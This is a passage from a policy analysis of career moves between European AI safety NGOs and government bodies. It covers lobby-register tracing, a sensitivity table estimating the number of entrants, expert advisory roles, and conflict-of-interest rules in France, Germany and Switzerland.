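Senior careers are easier to trace, and two from Berlin show that people can reach important posts in digital policy without earlier civil service experience. Evelyn Grass, who heads the digital ministry's AI division, is a former antitrust lawyer, according to Apolitical's *Building AI governance that keeps pace with technology*. Kirsten Rulf taught AI and compliance at Harvard Law School before she led digital and data policy at the Chancellery, where she negotiated the AI Act for Germany. She left for the consultancy BCG in April 2023, according to German American Conference's *Kirsten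 Rulf*. They came from law and academia, and neither is known to have worked for an AI risk NGO, though two careers are too few to show what ministries prefer.

The German lobby register looks useful for tracing moves, because an organisation must name the people who lobby for it and state whether they have held certain posts in or for the Bundestag, the federal government or the federal administration. Since a reform in 2024, this disclosure has covered the previous five years. Leicht's parliamentary job may therefore disappear from KIRA's entry after 2027.

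The field does not record later jobs, so comparing old and new versions of an entry can show that somebody has stopped lobbying for KIRA, but not whether they moved to BSI or to a private company.

The field does not cover everyone who works on policy. In December 2025 Lobbyregister listed only Leicht and Privitera as KIRA's lobbyists. Fox first appears in the June 2026 version, although he had signed the article that KIRA sent to the government in March 2025. An analyst who joined and left between two updates might never appear.

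Measuring what the NGOs contributed would require comparing their former staff with a comparison group, such as people of similar age and education who worked at other think tanks in Paris or Berlin, or applicants whom CeSIA nearly hired. Even a complete list of former staff would not be enough. If one in five former CeSIA analysts entered a ministry, and one in five of the nearly hired applicants did too, working at CeSIA would have made no visible difference to the analysts' chances of entering one, though it might still have changed which ministry they joined or how well they did the work.

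The organisations could fill much of the gap themselves if each published once a year how many policy staff had left and whether they went to national government, an EU body, a university, a company or another non-profit. With perhaps a dozen leavers in total, this would take an afternoon, but in teams this small a category of one could easily identify the person.

### How many entrants one could expect

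Without a count, the best available estimate is a calculation from three assumptions:

entrants per year = policy staff × share who leave each year × share of leavers who join a ministry

If the four organisations have 15 policy staff between them, a quarter leave each year, and a fifth of those who leave join a national ministry or AI safety institute, then 15 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.75 people would join one each year, or three every four years.

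All three inputs are guesses, some better supported than others. Fifteen roughly matches the team sizes that three of the organisations have published, but nobody outside the GPAI Policy Lab knows how many people it employs. A quarter leaving each year means an average stay of four years, which seems reasonable for jobs that depend on grants. There is no evidence for the last figure. The table changes one assumption at a time, then all three together.

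| Assumptions | Entrants a year |
|---|---|
| Base case: 15 staff, 25% leave, 20% of leavers join a ministry | 0.75 |
| 10 staff | 0.50 |
| 25 staff | 1.25 |
| 15% leave | 0.45 |
| 40% leave | 1.20 |
| 5% of leavers join a ministry | 0.19 |
| 40% of leavers join a ministry | 1.50 |
| All three at their low values | 0.08 |
| All three at their high values | 4.00 |

The estimates range from one entrant every 13 years to four a year. The share of leavers who join a ministry contributes more to that range than any other factor, and it is also the first figure an annual report on leavers would establish.

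In the base case, if the moves were spread evenly, each country would get one entrant every four years on average, and each of the four organisations would produce one about every five years. The four together might therefore count as a feeder long before any one of them did.

The searches found no one who had moved, but the base case could still easily be right. If moves happen independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), where m is the number one would expect to see. Two years at the base-case rate give m = 1.5 and a 22% chance that nobody moved. If searches find only half of those who do move, m falls to 0.75 and the chance of finding no one rises to 47%.

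With three entrants a year, the chance of an empty record would be only 5% on the same assumptions. But this depends heavily on what share of entrants the searches would find. If they would find only one in four, rather than one in two, it would take six entrants a year to make an empty record that unlikely. One in four may be closer to the truth, since ministries publish so little about junior staff. The evidence is therefore enough to doubt a large flow into government, but not to tell a small flow from none.

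### Advising without changing employer

Formal advisory work is far better documented than employment. At least seven people from the four organisations have done some.

| Person | Advisory role | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Tom David | Expert on the scientific panel on AI | EU |
| Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | Evaluator of harmful manipulation risks, 2026–2028 | EU AI Office |
| Charles Martinet | Independent expert in the Code of Practice process | EU |
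| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair for the Code's safety and security chapter; lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report* | EU; international report |
| Philip Fox | Co-author of the *International AI Safety Report* | International report |
| David Marti | Expert group on AI risk and accountability | OECD |
| Jimmy Farrell | Expert group on AI incidents | OECD |

Some of these roles carry much more weight than others. Segerie has a contract as part of a consortium with Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp, and concentrates on risk modelling, meaning the steps by which a model could cause harm. The AI Act gives the scientific panel a legal basis and lets its experts alert the AI Office to systemic risks. Membership of an OECD group is a looser tie. Segerie is listed as an OECD AI expert on his CV but as an observer on the OECD's page, *Charbel-Raphael Segerie*. Another OECD page,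 *David Marti*, lists Marti under "business", although he works for a think tank.

None of the roles in the table serves a national government directly. An organisation can advise its government without anyone being appointed to a role, as CeSIA did on the French evaluation body, so advice to national governments may be harder to trace. The AI Act also lets member states ask the scientific panel's experts to help with enforcement, possibly for a fee. BNetzA could therefore get David's advice on a particular case without hiring him or requiring him to speak German.

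Directors probably find advising more attractive than moving to a ministry. David can sit on an EU panel and keep running his own organisation, while a ministry job in Paris would give him a manager and a much narrower subject. A government also gets advice sooner this way, because it does not have to create a vacancy. But an adviser comments on the questions officials choose to ask, while someone inside the ministry can see the drafts, notice a question nobody has asked and follow the subject for years.

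Junior analysts are less likely to get advisory roles, because panels and expert groups usually choose people with established reputations. The growth of advisory work may therefore keep experienced people at the NGOs but do little for the career of someone who has been there for two years.

A temporary placement is between advice and employment. Sven Herpig, who leads work on cybersecurity policy at the Berlin think tank interface, spent November 2024 to March 2025 at the BSI and then returned. *Interview zur Hospitation im BSI* (Herpig 2025) covers what the administration and a think tank can learn from each other. No one from the four organisations is known to have had such a placement. A small NGO might prefer one to losing an employee for good, and the analyst would learn how an agency works before deciding whether to apply for a permanent job.

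### Donors and conflict-of-interest rules

Some people will object that donor-funded NGOs should not supply officials at all. A few foundations fund groups that share their view of AI, and people trained in that view would then advise ministers. Voters have no say in which groups are funded. The concern is plausible for KIRA, which depends heavily on a single foundation. In a small government unit, one former analyst might write every note the minister reads on loss of control over AI.

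Critics make a similar objection to people from industry. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* reports criticism of the European Commission president's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe of Siemens, who also had board positions at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai. The critics did not think suspending his board seats was enough to cut his ties to those companies. An NGO analyst normally has no shares or board seats to give up, but does have convictions and may hope to return to a job funded by the same donors.

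The usual reply is that governments can manage these conflicts with disclosure and rules on who may handle which files. National rules cover part of the problem, but which part varies by country.

France has the most developed checks on moves in both directions. Employers must consult the transparency authority, the HATVP, before appointing anyone who has worked in the private sector in the past three years to a minister's private office or one of the most senior administrative posts. Paid work for a private non-profit counts as private-sector work. For certain other sensitive posts, the employer makes the first check and can refer doubtful cases to an ethics officer and then to the HATVP. Many ordinary contract posts require no such check on entry. Private-office advisers must also declare their interests, including recent jobs, but the HATVP does not publish their declarations.

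French officials who leave for a private-sector job within three years must tell their employer, which checks for conflicts with their earlier duties. This can apply to contract staff. An analyst who went from CeSIA to the DGE and back might therefore face a closer check when leaving the DGE than when joining it. Criminal law also bars former officials, for three years, from working for a company they supervised or awarded contracts to.

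In Germany, the Administrative Procedure Act excludes officials from a case if they have already worked on it outside their official role, and requires them to report other grounds for suspecting bias. A former consultant, for example, could not handle a licence application they had worked on for a client. The Act restricts policy work much less, because drafting a bill or a briefing on AI risk is not an administrative case. A former KIRA employee who had lobbied for a particular legal form for DE-AISI could probably still write the ministry's paper on the question, unless a manager decided otherwise under the general duty of impartiality.

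Federal employees on collective-agreement contracts must report paid side jobs in advance. The duty to report jobs taken after leaving federal service applies mainly to retired civil servants, so it would not normally cover an analyst who returned to KIRA after three years. If the analyst became one of KIRA's named lobbyists, the lobby register would show their former public post.

Germany has stricter rules for people who work in a federal ministry while an outside employer still pays them. They may not draft laws, hold management posts or do work that directly affects the business interests of the organisation that sent them, and the placement should normally last no longer than six months. These restrictions address the donor objection more directly than the rules on ordinary recruits do, because a donor would still be paying the person working in the ministry.

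Swiss federal employees must withdraw from a matter if a personal interest or another reason, such as a job offer from someone involved, could make them biased. They have to report paid outside activities and need permission for those that could create a conflict. For some senior posts, the employer can agree a waiting period before the person takes a new job in a related field. The withdrawal rule is the main one that would apply to a junior official from Pour Demain, so a lot would depend on whether the head of section recognised the conflict.

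None of the three countries bars a recruit because donors paid for an earlier job, and the entry rules do not routinely require the former employer to name its donors. Whether donors are named depends on the NGO or on a lobby register. KIRA's register entry names the foundations and individuals who gave large sums, including the Mercator foundation in 2025. CeSIA named most of its main funders in its launch announcement but described one only as "a recently established Swedish foundation", so a French ministry worried about donor influence would have to ask which foundation that was.

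The reply to the objection is therefore strongest for people who leave the NGO completely, join a team with other specialists and avoid files they lobbied on. It is weaker for an outside adviser who still draws an NGO salary. EU rules address part of this problem by requiring experts on the scientific panel to be independent of AI providers and to publish a declaration of interests. But an expert who is independent of AI providers may still depend on donors, and a declaration helps only if the officials who commission the advice read it and also consult someone else.
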